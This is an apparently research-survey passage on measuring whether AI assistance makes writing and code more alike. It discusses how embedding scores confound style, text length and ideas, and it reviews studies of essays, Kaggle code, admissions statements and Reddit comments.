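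Pairs of texts with similar grammar also got higher ratings for similarity of meaning, perhaps because texts that make the same point often use similar sentences. This means grammar isn't purely a matter of style, so we can't use the correlation of 0.53 to estimate how much of the embedding score comes from style.

### Changing topic and style separately

A clean way to compare the effects of topic and style is to change one while holding the other fixed. Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) did this in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, using two French books. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* tells the same story of a bus journey repeatedly in different styles. Félix Fénéon's *Nouvelles en trois lignes* contains very short news items on many topics, all in one ironic style. GPT-4o rewrote each set of texts in the other book's style, which produced four classes of 73 texts.

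| | One style | Many styles |
|---|---|---|
| One topic | Queneau's stories, rewritten like Fénéon | Queneau's originals |
| Many topics | Fénéon's originals | Fénéon's items, rewritten like Queneau |

Icard and colleagues repeated the procedure with published English translations. They embedded all the texts with twelve models, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, and measured the average distance from each class's embeddings to their center. The table shows how many of the twelve models gave the expected result.

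| Expected result | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| Many topics more spread out than one, in many styles | 11 | 12 |
| Many topics more spread out than one, in one style | 12 | 11 |
| Many styles more spread out than one, on many topics | 12 | 12 |
| Many styles more spread out than one, on one topic | 8 | 5 |
| Many topics in one style more spread out than one topic in many styles | 9 | 11 |

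Topic has a consistent effect, and the last row suggests that it is usually stronger than the effect of style. The fourth row is the most relevant to studies in which everyone answers the same question, but its results are mixed. In English, six of the twelve models gave a significant result in the wrong direction, with the bus stories more spread out when they were written in one style than in many.

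The instructions to GPT-4o may help explain this. The English instructions for the bus stories required Fénéon's style and fewer than 30 words, while the French instructions set no length limit. The comparison in English therefore changed length as well as style, and *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* shows that shortening texts can make them less similar to one another. The word limit could have reduced the similarity among the single-style stories by more than their shared style increased it.

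UMAP makes the size of the effects hard to interpret. It is designed to keep neighboring texts together, but it tends to stretch crowded regions and shrink sparse ones, so a class that looks twice as wide on the map may not be twice as diverse in the original embeddings. The study provides good evidence about the direction of the topic effect, but it can't be used to calculate w. Queneau's styles also differ from each other far more than the styles of ordinary people's essays do.

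In a follow-up, *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), the same group had three language models rewrite 96 versions of another bus story in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, then embedded the results with thirteen models. They correlated differences in the texts' distance from the center of their class with differences in features such as sentence length, letter frequencies and the number of names. Most of the significant correlations were between 0.1 and 0.2, which the researchers call "moderate-to-weak"; a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 4% of the variation. Some of the strongest were with the number of people, places and organizations in a text, which is arguably content rather than style.

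### A wrong fact or a different style

A faithful rewrite can be farther from the original in embedding space than a copy with a factual error. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) built the benchmark FOF-Bench from 83,263 short passages, including encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts and stories. A language model wrote two versions of each passage, one that kept the facts but changed the style, and one that kept nearly all the wording but changed one fact. For example, one passage describes particles moving past a magnesium surface, and the altered copy changes magnesium to beryllium.

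Adeola tested a small embedding model on 8,327 of these trios. In 99.58% of them, the model placed the copy with the wrong fact closer to the original than it placed the faithful rewrite. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for that copy and 0.827 for the rewrite.

This result is less damning because the rewrites differed from the originals in length as well as style. They averaged 574 words, compared with 116 for the originals and the altered copies. Length, or something that goes with it, seems to explain part of the gap, since the altered copy's lead was 0.119 among the quarter of rewrites that had expanded the least and 0.217 among the quarter that had expanded the most. The lead was still large in the first group, but most of those rewrites were also much longer than the originals, so we can't tell from the benchmark how the model would score rewrites of equal length.

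The altered copy also keeps almost all of the original's content. If two residents submitted the same page-long plan for Mill Street with different closing dates, most people would say they had nearly the same idea. FOF-Bench measures sensitivity to small factual changes, which is a different skill from separating the main ideas in a set of essays. It also tests only one small model, and nobody checked a sample of the machine-written versions by hand.

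Another test used a collection of texts called DiSC. Given a text, the same model had to rank one with the same content in a different style above one with different content. It succeeded 99.87% of the time. Style rarely outweighs content when the content differs a lot, but it can when the content differs only slightly.

DiSC also allows a rough estimate of the style share, w. Versions of the same text in different styles had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. If their content was identical and their styles had a similarity of 0, the style-share model gives 1 − w = 0.79, so w is 0.21. If their styles had a similarity of 0.5, w would be 0.42. If the rewriting also changed some of the content, w would be lower. The share of 0.2 in the earlier example is therefore plausible, at least for this embedding model.

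Further training can make a model less sensitive to style, but it can also raise the similarity scores of texts that differ in meaning. Adeola trained the model to place faithful rewrites closer to the originals than altered copies. The average similarity between different styles of the same DiSC text rose from 0.79 to 0.96, and the faithful rewrite now came first in 29% of the FOF-Bench trios. But the average cosine between sentences that contradicted each other also rose, from 0.30 to 0.80. The model had partly learned to give everything a high score, so the higher similarity between styles doesn't by itself show that it had learned to ignore style.

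### Essays by people and by language models

Results from Su and colleagues also suggest that a large difference in style can leave an embedding score almost unchanged. The human and machine essays they compared had nearly equal mean pairwise distances under mpnet (0.825 and 0.824). Under Style-Embedding, a model trained to recognize authors' styles across different topics, the distances for the same essays were 0.348 for people and 0.089 for the models. The Vendi score on the style embeddings was 3.3 for people and 1.57 for the models.

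Su and colleagues' sample allows a fairly clean test of style because it has one human essay and one machine essay for each question. Each pair within a group therefore compares essays on different questions, so ideas had little opportunity to converge, but a shared style should still have made every pair more alike. If style had a 0.2 share of mpnet's score and mpnet measured style on the same scale as Style-Embedding, the machine essays' mean distance would have been about 0.05 lower than the human essays', but the actual gap was 0.001.

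The simplest explanation is that style has very little effect on mpnet's scores for essays like these. But the scores of the two embedding models aren't comparable, and the styles might differ much less along the directions that mpnet uses. The machine essays could also have been slightly more varied in content, which would offset the effect of their shared style. The machine essays did have somewhat lower Vendi scores under mpnet.

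Style therefore does not necessarily explain every rise in similarity among AI-assisted texts. When bonuses rewarded quality, Jo and Raghavan found that AI-assisted camera pitches were 0.098 more similar than unaided ones, as measured by mpnet. If mpnet gives style as little weight in short pitches as it seems to in these essays, most of that rise must come from something else, such as shared selling points. The essay comparison also does not show whether machine essays on the same question contain varied ideas, because it included no pairs of machine essays on the same question.

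The effect of style differs between embedding models, with an estimated share of 0.21 for one and an effect near zero for another, so researchers shouldn't borrow a style share from someone else's study. They can estimate it for their own model by having a sample of texts rewritten in several styles, checking that the ideas stayed the same, and measuring how much the embeddings change.

### Reading meaning into grammar edits

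*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* uses embeddings to argue that language models change the meaning of people's writing even when they are asked only to improve the grammar. The essays came from 86 university students, who wrote about self-driving cars in 2021 and revised their drafts after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the original drafts to three language models with various editing instructions, then compared the models' edits with the students' own revisions.

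The researchers embedded every draft, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, and drew an arrow from each original to its revision. The arrows for students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for language models' revisions were longer and pointed the same way, into a region with no human-written essays. The paper treats distance on this map as a difference in meaning and concludes that grammar edits significantly alter what people wrote.

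The instructions given to the model weaken this conclusion. The abstract's claim is about grammar edits that also used the expert's feedback. That feedback covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so the model had a reason to change the content. Under a Gemini embedding model, the average shift was 0.033 to 0.042 with the feedback but only 0.010 to 0.013 without it.

The paper also reports large shifts after "minimal" edits, but the instruction for these, "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," allows a complete rewrite. Without feedback, GPT-5-mini's "minimal" edits moved the essays' MiniLM embeddings by 0.240. Its grammar edits, which came closest to pure corrections, moved them by 0.051.

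Even a large shift in a common direction could come from style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three language models rewrite personal narratives, then mapped the texts using only word length and short sequences of letters, features meant to capture style. All three models moved the texts toward a similar region, as in the embedding study. Whichever model rewrote them, more than 85% of the narratives could no longer be matched to their originals by style.

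Parallel arrows aren't good evidence of convergence either. If everyone in the town walks a kilometer north, they stay as far apart as before. To show that the essays became more alike, a researcher has to compare their spread before and after editing.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) interprets the same kind of number in the opposite way, treating high cosine similarity between originals and rewrites by language models as evidence that the rewrites kept the original meaning. Four of its authors also rated 20 pairs of Reddit posts and rewrites for similarity of meaning, and the average rating was 2.97 out of 3. The check was small and the raters knew the purpose of the study, but it shows that extensive rewriting can preserve most of a text's meaning.

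*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also has evidence that doesn't depend on embeddings. The most direct is a passage from a student's essay, shown before and after Claude Haiku edited it for grammar. The student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready. In the edited version, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, yet America still isn't ready. The edit reversed the student's reason and removed the "perhaps". A few chosen examples show that such changes happen, but the paper doesn't count how often.

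The paper also includes an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. GPT-4o judged the position of each essay, and the share of neutral essays was 69% higher among heavy users of AI than among people without access to it. This is evidence about positions rather than wording. But the researchers randomized only access, and participants chose how much to use the tool. People with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. The heavy users also had the tool generate much of their text, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of grammar edits.

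Changes in vocabulary and grammar are harder to interpret. When asked for a general revision, the language models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used many more adjectives. Pronouns could drop because a model replaced "I think" with an impersonal phrase, which is mostly a change of style, or because it deleted a personal story, which removes part of the argument. Heavy users in the experiment said their essays sounded less like them, which fits a loss of personal style at least as well as a change of opinion.

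The last evidence comes from about 18,000 peer reviews from an AI conference, half by people and half apparently by language models, with one of each for every paper. GPT-4o labeled the strengths and weaknesses that each review mentioned. The machine reviews were less likely to mention clarity and more likely to mention reproducibility. Since both reviews in each pair covered the same paper, a difference in subject can't explain this difference in content. But these models wrote whole reviews instead of correcting someone else's.

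There is much stronger evidence that language models change content when they write or freely revise a text than when they only correct it. For grammar edits, it is still unknown how many essays ended up with a different claim or reason. People could count them by comparing the drafts side by side, using one of the procedures that separate wording from ideas.

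## Measuring wording and ideas separately

To avoid mistaking shared style for shared ideas, researchers can rewrite every text in one neutral style before comparing them, reduce each text to a list of its main points, or have people code the ideas by hand. They can also score wording and content separately and check whether the two scores are correlated. Rewriting and summarizing usually rely on a language model, which can itself make texts more alike.

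Two large studies that scored wording and content separately reached different conclusions. Burtch found that code from programming contests had become more alike in its wording, with no clear change in approach. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues) found that the wording of college admissions essays had become more varied while their ideas had become less distinct.

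### Rewriting every text in one style

If a language model rewrote the town's six answers about traffic as plain sentences of similar length, Ana's and Ben's answers would look much alike, as they should, since both want a fee on cars. But the comparison is fair only if the rewriting doesn't change the ideas. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, language models given expert feedback on an essay changed its meaning even when told to edit only the grammar.

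A rewriting model can also make people's ideas more similar, for instance by replacing an unusual argument with a familiar one. Suppose it raises a group's idea similarity from S to S + a(1 − S), where a is the fraction of the gap between S and 1 that it closes. The table shows two cases, with the unaided group first in each cell and the AI-assisted group second.

| True similarity | Share of the gap closed | Similarity after rewriting |
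|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.40 | 30% and 30% | 0.51 and 0.58 |
| 0.30 and 0.30 | 30% and 20% | 0.51 and 0.44 |

In the first case, rewriting hides almost a third of a real difference. In the second, the groups are equally varied, but the unaided writers seem more alike because the model changed their rougher texts more.

Models seem to change rough texts more than polished ones. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini revised 1,375 student essays, and GPT-5 graded the originals and revisions. Under one instruction, to improve the essay but keep its topic and general direction, the third of the essays with the weakest logical connections rose from an average cohesion grade of 2.09 out of 5 to 4.07, while the strongest third rose only from 3.49 to 4.12.

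A neutral rewrite might reasonably even out cohesion, which is largely a matter of style. But the average grade for argument depth (the layers of reasoning between claims and evidence) also rose from 2.13 to 3.04, and the variance of the grades fell by 47%. Asking a model to "improve" a text is therefore a poor way to neutralize its style. The instruction should ask only for a change of wording and forbid new arguments.

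Researchers often check a rewrite by comparing it with its original. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* had three language models rewrite texts under 12 instructions, and 87% of the cosine similarities between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. It didn't compare these similarities with those between unrelated texts, so it's hard to tell whether 0.95 is high.

Even a high similarity between each rewrite and its original wouldn't rule out convergence. In a large group with a homogeneity score of 0.50, a typical embedding lies about 45 degrees from the group's average direction. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a move of 18 degrees. If every rewrite moved 18 degrees toward the average, the homogeneity score would rise to about 0.80, although each rewrite would still have a similarity of 0.95 to its original.

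Better tests start from texts whose ideas the researcher already knows.

- Write twenty different proposals in one style and have the model rewrite them. A reader who sees only the rewrites should still be able to match each one to its proposal.
- Write one proposal in several styles. The rewrites should be about as similar to one another as repeated rewrites of a single text.
- Repeat both tests with rough and polished writing, and with a model from another developer, to find out whether the rewriting treats the study's groups differently.

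### Extracting and grouping key points

Reducing a text to its key points removes more of its style than rewriting it does, and people can read the key points. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) is an early example of this approach. In its experiment, 38 freelance writers wrote 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. They worked alone, with the language model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When working with a model, they could press a key to see five possible continuations of their text. The models supplied about a third of the characters in the assisted essays.

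Another language model summarized each essay as a list of key points, about seven on average. The number of points didn't differ significantly between groups, so any difference in variety isn't simply due to longer lists. Padmakumar and He then grouped points that shared enough words in the same order, as measured by ROUGE-L, and divided the number of groups by the number of points. A higher distance limit in the table allows less similar points into the same group.

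| Distance limit | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| 0.6 | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| 0.7 | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| 0.8 | 54.3% | 51.4% | 49.4% |

InstructGPT essays had the least variety at every limit, and the differences from the other two groups were significant. This agreement is reassuring because the score depends heavily on where the researcher sets the limit. But grouping by shared words brings back some of the problem that extraction was supposed to solve. It separates points that make the same claim in different words and may merge points that make different claims in similar words.

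A worked example from Padmakumar and He shows how this can happen. They sorted six key points from two essays on mindfulness in schools into four groups, for a score of 4/6. In one merged pair, both points are that students shouldn't feel forced to take part, which is clearly a shared idea. The other pair joins a recommendation about what lessons should focus on to a claim that mindfulness helps with stress and emotional regulation. A strict reader would keep these two apart and score the example 5/6.

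Padmakumar and He also recorded every keystroke, so they could estimate whether the writer or the model contributed each key point. The writers' own points were about as similar to one another in the InstructGPT group as in the GPT-3 group, but InstructGPT's points were more similar to one another than GPT-3's. So the convergence seems to have come from the model's text, and the writers' own arguments seem to have changed little. However, the significance tests for similarity treated the essays as independent, although only 38 people wrote them.

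Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, measured similarity with embeddings instead of word overlap. Participants wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one, either alone, with one assistant, or with two assistants in different roles. A language model extracted three to five key points from each essay, and the researchers calculated the average cosine similarity between points from essays on the same prompt. The average was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two.

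The increase with one assistant is small, and its p-value of 0.033 wouldn't be significant after a standard correction for the three comparisons between groups. The difference between one and two assistants had a p-value of 0.065, so the evidence that a second assistant preserves diversity is weak. Kumar and colleagues compared the model's grades for essay quality with those of two human raters, but a model that grades essays well may still extract points badly.

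Extraction goes wrong when the model makes specific ideas generic. If it summarizes a rush-hour fee and a parking tax as "discourage driving", two proposals become one. The model can also lose more detail for some groups than for others, for example if it summarizes polished essays faithfully but uses stock phrases for rambling ones.

A useful test is to have an assistant polish only the style of essays by unaided writers, have people confirm that the ideas survived, and then extract key points from both versions. If the points from the polished essays are more alike than those from the originals, the extractor is responding to style. Extracting points twice from the same essays shows how much of the variation is noise. It also helps to have people list the points in a few dozen essays from each group.

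### Coding ideas by hand

Human coders can follow a rule that no embedding enforces, such as counting support for a street closure and opposition to it as different ideas. For the Kaggle contests that Burtch studied, coders might record each entry's main algorithm, the features it builds from the data and how it tests its predictions. They could then count the distinct combinations, as Deng and colleagues did for product ideas.

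Coding is slow, and the result depends on the categories. If the coders write their list after reading mostly older entries, they may put every new approach under "other", which makes a period of innovation look like convergence. Coders may also recognize AI-written text and expect it to be unoriginal. Hiding the dates doesn't prevent this, but giving the coders key points or a neutral rewrite can help, provided the rewriting method has itself been tested and passed. Even careful coders can't recover what a text leaves out, as with Chloe's and Dev's identical sentences.

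### Syntax and approach in programming contests

Code offers a relatively clean way to score wording and ideas separately, because two programs can use different variable names and still solve a problem the same way. Burtch collected 61,565 public Python submissions, dated 2019 to mid-2026, from 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. Burtch removed comments and direct copies of other people's entries, and kept each contestant's last submission before the deadline.

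One measure was the TF-IDF distance between entries in the same contest, based on single code tokens and pairs of tokens. The other was the distance between the entries' embeddings from Voyage code-3, a model developers use to search for code by what it does. The two measures gave very different results on 25 synthetic programs that combined five machine learning methods with five styles of variable names.

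| Pair of programs | TF-IDF distance | Voyage distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Burtch then fitted a linear trend to the contests held before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and estimated how much the trend changed afterward. The last column shows each monthly change multiplied by the 43 months to the end of the data.

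| Measure | Change in trend per month | 95% interval | Over 43 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF distance | −0.0017 | −0.0029 to −0.0005 | −0.073 |
| Voyage distance | −0.0007 | −0.0021 to 0.0006 | −0.030 |
| TF-IDF effective rank | −0.160 | −0.239 to −0.081 | −6.9 |
| Voyage effective rank | +0.044 | −0.019 to 0.106 | +1.9 |

Both TF-IDF measures changed significantly, but neither Voyage measure did. Burtch concludes that AI tools are standardizing how contestants write their solutions without narrowing their problem-solving strategies.

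The clearest case of shared wording is the "random seed", an arbitrary number that makes a program's results repeatable. Many programmers choose 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and hardly anyone would call that choice an idea about how to solve the problem. By May 2026, 91.9% of the submissions that set a seed used 42 at least once. The share rose by 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT, and the regression implies a rise of about 1.2 points a month afterward. (Burtch's text gives 0.92, but that is the increase in the monthly rate.)

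### How much convergence the code study could have missed

A significant result for one measure and a nonsignificant result for another don't show that the two differ. The intervals for the two distance trends overlap a lot. A rough calculation from those intervals puts the p-value for the difference between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on how closely the errors in the two estimates are related. The difference is much clearer for effective rank.

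The synthetic programs give a rough idea of how many approaches could disappear without the distance measure detecting it. If five methods are equally common, two random entries use different methods 80% of the time, so the average Voyage distance is 0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.03, or 0.222. With three equally common methods it is 0.190, and with two it is 0.150. Over 43 months, the 95% interval for the Voyage trend runs from a fall of 0.090 to a rise of 0.026. If distances in real contests are similar to the synthetic ones, going from five methods to two would lower the average by 0.072, which is within that interval.

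Another embedding model, from Cohere, gave a slightly positive trend, with an interval that includes falls as large as 0.047. This makes a very large fall less likely, but a moderate one is still possible.

The steady Voyage effective rank is also weak evidence that diversity was preserved. Effective rank measures how evenly variation is spread over directions, not how much variation there is. Suppose differences between methods lie along four directions, each with 10% of the variance, and the other 60% is spread evenly over 40 other directions. The effective rank is about 31. If everyone adopts the same method, the four directions disappear and the effective rank rises to 40.

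Burtch also tested the link with AI more directly, using a classifier that detects comments written by language models. The share of submissions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 17% by mid-2026. In contests where the flagged share was 10 percentage points higher, TF-IDF distances were 0.017 lower and Voyage distances were 0.009 lower. Both associations were significant. Burtch adjusted each measure for the other, so shared syntax probably doesn't explain all of the Voyage result.

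If that association were causal, a 16-point rise in AI use would lower the Voyage distance by about 0.014. The trend analysis couldn't detect such a small change, because its margin of error over 43 months is about ±0.058. The association weakens the claim that approaches stayed equally diverse, but it doesn't prove that AI narrowed them, since contests that attract more AI use may differ in other ways.

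The best evidence for Burtch's conclusion may come from splitting the code into parts. Variable names and calls for loading, handling and plotting data became more alike after ChatGPT, while calls to machine learning algorithms showed no significant convergence (p = 0.43). This test doesn't depend on what Voyage can detect. However, library names converged about as much as variable names, and choosing between a neural network library and a decision tree library is partly a choice of approach.

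Together, the results are good evidence that syntax became more similar and that the range of approaches didn't collapse, though they don't show that the range stayed the same. Burtch doesn't report a control for code length, which could affect both measures.

### Variation in complexity and structure

Essays can also become more alike in complexity. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* scored about 778,000 stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts on five features, including type-token ratio, the number of words used only once and the distance between grammatically linked words. It then measured how much the scores varied from text to text within each month.

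After ChatGPT's release, the variance trended downward relative to its earlier trend in all three collections, though in the abstracts it was already falling. Only the local news had a significant immediate drop, and it was also the collection where AI use didn't significantly predict later changes in variance.

The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence because it compared the same texts before and after rewriting. It used 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Rewriting usually lowered the variance. For example, when the language model Llama 3 rephrased the stories, the variance halved, from 0.0091 to 0.0045. But when the same model corrected the abstracts' syntax and grammar, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

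These variances don't measure shared wording, let alone shared ideas. Two texts can have the same type-token ratio with no words in common. Several of the features also depend on text length, so their variance can fall because the texts have become more similar in length.

Inoshita and colleagues applied the same approach to essay structure. They had GPT-5-mini revise each essay under three separate instructions: improve the essay, rewrite it in the model's own way, or strengthen the argument and add counterarguments. The variance in cohesion grades fell by 68% to 78% under all three. The variance in argument depth fell by about half under the first two instructions but rose by 89% under the third, which was more detailed. The researchers conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI.

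However, the grades describe each essay separately, and two essays can get the same grade for completely different arguments. The detailed instruction asked for counterarguments, and as expected, the average grade for the number and integration of viewpoints rose from 1.62 to 3.43. But the model may have added the same counterarguments to every essay. The model also rewrote finished essays automatically, without collaborating with students, so the study's results concern how the model edits more than how students think.

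### Admissions essays before and after ChatGPT

Moon and colleagues studied personal statements by 372,793 college applicants in their preprint *Impersonal Statements*, up from 83,160 in an early version. The newest version compares essays from before and after ChatGPT's release at three levels.

| Level | Comparison | Change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Variety of word choice | More diverse |
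| Sentences | Sentences within one essay | Less diverse |
| Documents | Whole essays by different applicants | Less distinct |

Moon and colleagues call this combination "semantic disjunction" and say they predicted it. Raters still judged the later essays more creative, apparently because their words were more varied.

Only the document-level measure compares different people's ideas. A fall in sentence-level diversity could mean that an essay contains fewer ideas, or that the writer stayed on one subject and developed it better. The AI revisions that Inoshita and colleagues studied had much higher cohesion, and sentences that follow closely from one another often have similar embeddings.

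The results also depend on how the researchers scored each level. Georgetown University's *Creativity in Admissions*, a related project, uses semantic distance and language models to score essays. If the word-level score is the average semantic distance between an essay's words, rather than a type-token ratio, an essay that jumps between unrelated topics could score higher than one with a larger vocabulary.

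Essay length could also affect the results, and the newest abstract doesn't mention a control for it. Longer essays tend to use more different words and to be more similar to each other, so an increase in length could explain both the more varied words and the less distinct essays if the word score counts different words. A change in length couldn't easily explain both if the score is a type-token ratio, which tends to fall as essays get longer. Admissions essays usually have a word limit, which restricts changes in length but doesn't prevent them.

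The three controlled experiments are important because the before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes in applicants or essay questions. According to an opinion piece in the Greek newspaper To Vima, students supplied admissions essays from before 2022 and used AI either to revise them or to write new ones. Both kinds of AI-assisted essay had more varied words but less varied ideas, and were less distinct than the originals, though the revised essays stayed more distinct than the new ones. This is good evidence that AI can cause the pattern. It doesn't show how much of the change among real applicants came from AI, which depends on how many used it and for what.

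### Why the two studies differ

Code became more alike while essays came to use more varied words. Both findings can be true because Burtch compared different people's code, whereas lexical diversity is usually measured within each essay. If every applicant replaced "hard" with the same five impressive synonyms, each essay would use more varied words, and the essays would also have more words in common. Something like this may be happening, since *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026), another study of admissions essays, reports that the essays' surface-level linguistic features converged after 2023.

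The disagreement about ideas is harder to explain away, although measurement may account for part of it. Burtch's data can't rule out a moderate narrowing of approaches. The loss of distinctness among applicants could come partly from a shared AI style, because embeddings of whole essays reflect some style. Rewriting a sample of the essays in one neutral style, or comparing their key points, would show how much of the loss remains without that shared style.

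Differences between the tasks could also produce a real difference in convergence. Everyone in a Kaggle contest works on the same problem, so the subject can't converge any further. Contestants see their rankings, and an approach that beats everyone else's can win a prize. Applicants can choose which experience to write about and what lesson to draw from it, so much more can converge. They also want to stand out, but they can't see the other essays and may not notice that an assistant has suggested the same lesson to thousands of people.

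Burtch proposes that AI makes people's work more alike only in the choices they leave to it. A programmer may tell an assistant which algorithm to use but let it pick the seed and the variable names. An applicant who asks for a complete essay leaves both the theme and the wording to the assistant. This would explain why AI revisions of admissions essays stayed more distinct than new AI essays, and why convergence in the experiment by Padmakumar and He came from the points that InstructGPT supplied. Burtch also cites a randomized trial in which ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing their ideas.

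If this explanation is right, the results on Kaggle may not last. Contestants who trust newer models enough to simply ask for a winning entry would let the model choose the approach too, so approaches could converge. Researchers could test the explanation by recording people's prompts, marking which choices each person specified, and measuring diversity separately for specified and unspecified choices.

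## Handling differences in text length

Longer texts usually have more similar embeddings than shorter ones. Because of this, the Reddit study that Liu withdrew wrongly reported that conservatives' comments became more alike after the release of ChatGPT.

### Why longer texts have closer embeddings

Many models average the lists of numbers for a text's words, which cancels out much of what is peculiar to individual words and keeps what they share. Suppose each word's list is the sum of a part that all words share, with a squared length of 1, and a part peculiar to that word, also with a squared length of 1. If the peculiar parts are unrelated, averaging L words shrinks their combined squared length to 1/L and leaves the shared part as it was. The typical cosine between two unrelated texts of L words is then

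cosine = 1 / (1 + 1/L)

which is 0.91 for texts of ten words and 0.99 for texts of 150.

With real models, the effect of length depends on the model. When Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths, the homogeneity score rose by 0.064 between ten words and 150 under DeBERTa, the model in the original study. Under BGE it rose by 0.160, from 0.452 to 0.612, so a model trained to compare whole texts can still be sensitive to length. Under mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and showed no consistent trend.

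Researchers disagree about the main cause. In *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) attribute the effect to attention, the mechanism by which a model mixes information between the words of a text. This mixing smooths out differences between words, especially in longer texts.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* that the variety of content in texts affects how close together their embeddings are more than length does. They lengthened sentences from scientific abstracts by repeating each one, by adding the sentences that came after it, or by adding random sentences from the collection. When texts grew from one sentence to ten, repetition, which adds length but no new content, reduced the average distance between their embeddings. Adding random sentences reduced it about three times as much.

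The lengths of the texts used in training matter too. In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on pairs of questions that averaged 14 tokens. After training, the questions "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" had a cosine similarity of 0.06, which rose to 0.42 when each question was repeated 100 times. Before that training, repetition tended to lower the model's cosine similarities.

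Text length can shift the cosine a lot even if no single dimension of the embedding correlates strongly with length, because many weak correlations can add up. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) reports no strong correlation between any single dimension of its model's embeddings and a summary's relative length, and concludes that length is unlikely to shift the cosine much. But the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across dimensions, while chance would produce only about 0.015 with 4,410 independent texts. Cutting the same texts to several lengths and comparing their cosines is a more direct test.

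### How shrinking comments produced a false break

The Reddit data contain 6.06 million comments by 37,231 authors, posted from 2019 to 2025 in two forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. Liu sorted users into left and right by the political labels they displayed. The original study used DeBERTa to calculate a monthly homogeneity score for each group. Among right-leaning users in r/AskConservatives, the score had been falling, which looked like growing diversity, but after November 2022 it jumped 0.0081 above its earlier trend. The score for left-leaning users in r/AskALiberal moved far less, so the study concluded that AI had made only conservative discussion more uniform.

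The average comment by right-leaning users in r/AskConservatives shrank from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then leveled off. This pattern can produce a false break in four steps.

1. Comments get shorter, so the homogeneity score falls.
2. Comments stop getting shorter, so the score stops falling.
3. The researcher fits a straight line to all the months before ChatGPT, including the steep early decline, and extends it into the following years.
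4. The extended line keeps falling while the actual score stays flat. The gap between them looks like a sudden rise in similarity.

The table shows this with made-up numbers, in which each word of average length adds 0.0005 to the score.

| Year | Average words | Homogeneity score | Line fitted to 2019–2022 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 100 | 0.950 | 0.948 | +0.002 |
| 2020 | 80 | 0.940 | 0.941 | −0.001 |
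| 2021 | 60 | 0.930 | 0.934 | −0.004 |
| 2022 | 60 | 0.930 | 0.927 | +0.003 |
| 2023 | 60 | 0.930 | 0.920 | +0.010 |

The analysis finds a break of 0.010 in 2023, although nothing changes that year. If the researcher had started in 2021, the fitted line would have been flat and the analysis would have found no break. The start year had a similar effect in real data. When Liu and Shu started the series in 2019, the difference between the two groups' breaks was 3.26 standard deviations (p = 0.002). When they started it in 2021, after most of the decline in length had occurred, the difference was 1.03 standard deviations (p = 0.18).

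The original study found the same result with several statistical designs, including one that matched similar groups of users. This agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the designs relied on embedding scores with the same weakness. The study also repeated the analysis with 2,377 different dates in place of ChatGPT's release. The conservative shift at the real date was almost exactly in the middle of the results, so it was not unusual. Liu now says that this should have been the main test.

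### The length placebo

The truncation experiment shows that length can change the score, but not how much of the Reddit result came from length. The average Reddit comment shrank from 109 words to 61, a much smaller change than the experiment's cut from 150 words to ten. A length placebo would measure length's effect on the Reddit result directly, and another researcher could run one as follows.

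1. Put the embeddings of all the texts in the study into one pool and record each text's word count.
2. Divide the pool into narrow length bins. For Reddit, Liu and Shu made the top of each bin about 1.4 times the bottom, for example 60 to 85 words.
3. For each group and month, replace every text with a random text from the same bin, regardless of who wrote it or when.
4. Recalculate the homogeneity scores and rerun the whole analysis, including the regression.
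5. Repeat the procedure about fifty times and compare the average result with the real one.

The placebo data have nearly the same lengths as the real data in every group and month, but the link between a text and its author, topic and date is gone. If the placebo analysis gives the same result as the real one, length is enough to explain the finding. The procedure takes little compute because it reuses embeddings the researcher has already computed.

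For Reddit, Liu and Shu ran the placebo on a sample of 915,225 comments. They subtracted the left-leaning group's break from the right-leaning group's (difference-in-differences). The result was 0.0089 with the real comments and averaged 0.0072 with the placebo comments, so length alone reproduced 81% of the asymmetry. The placebo result was statistically significant in 58% of the fifty runs. The placebo's monthly scores for conservatives correlated at 0.97 with the real scores.

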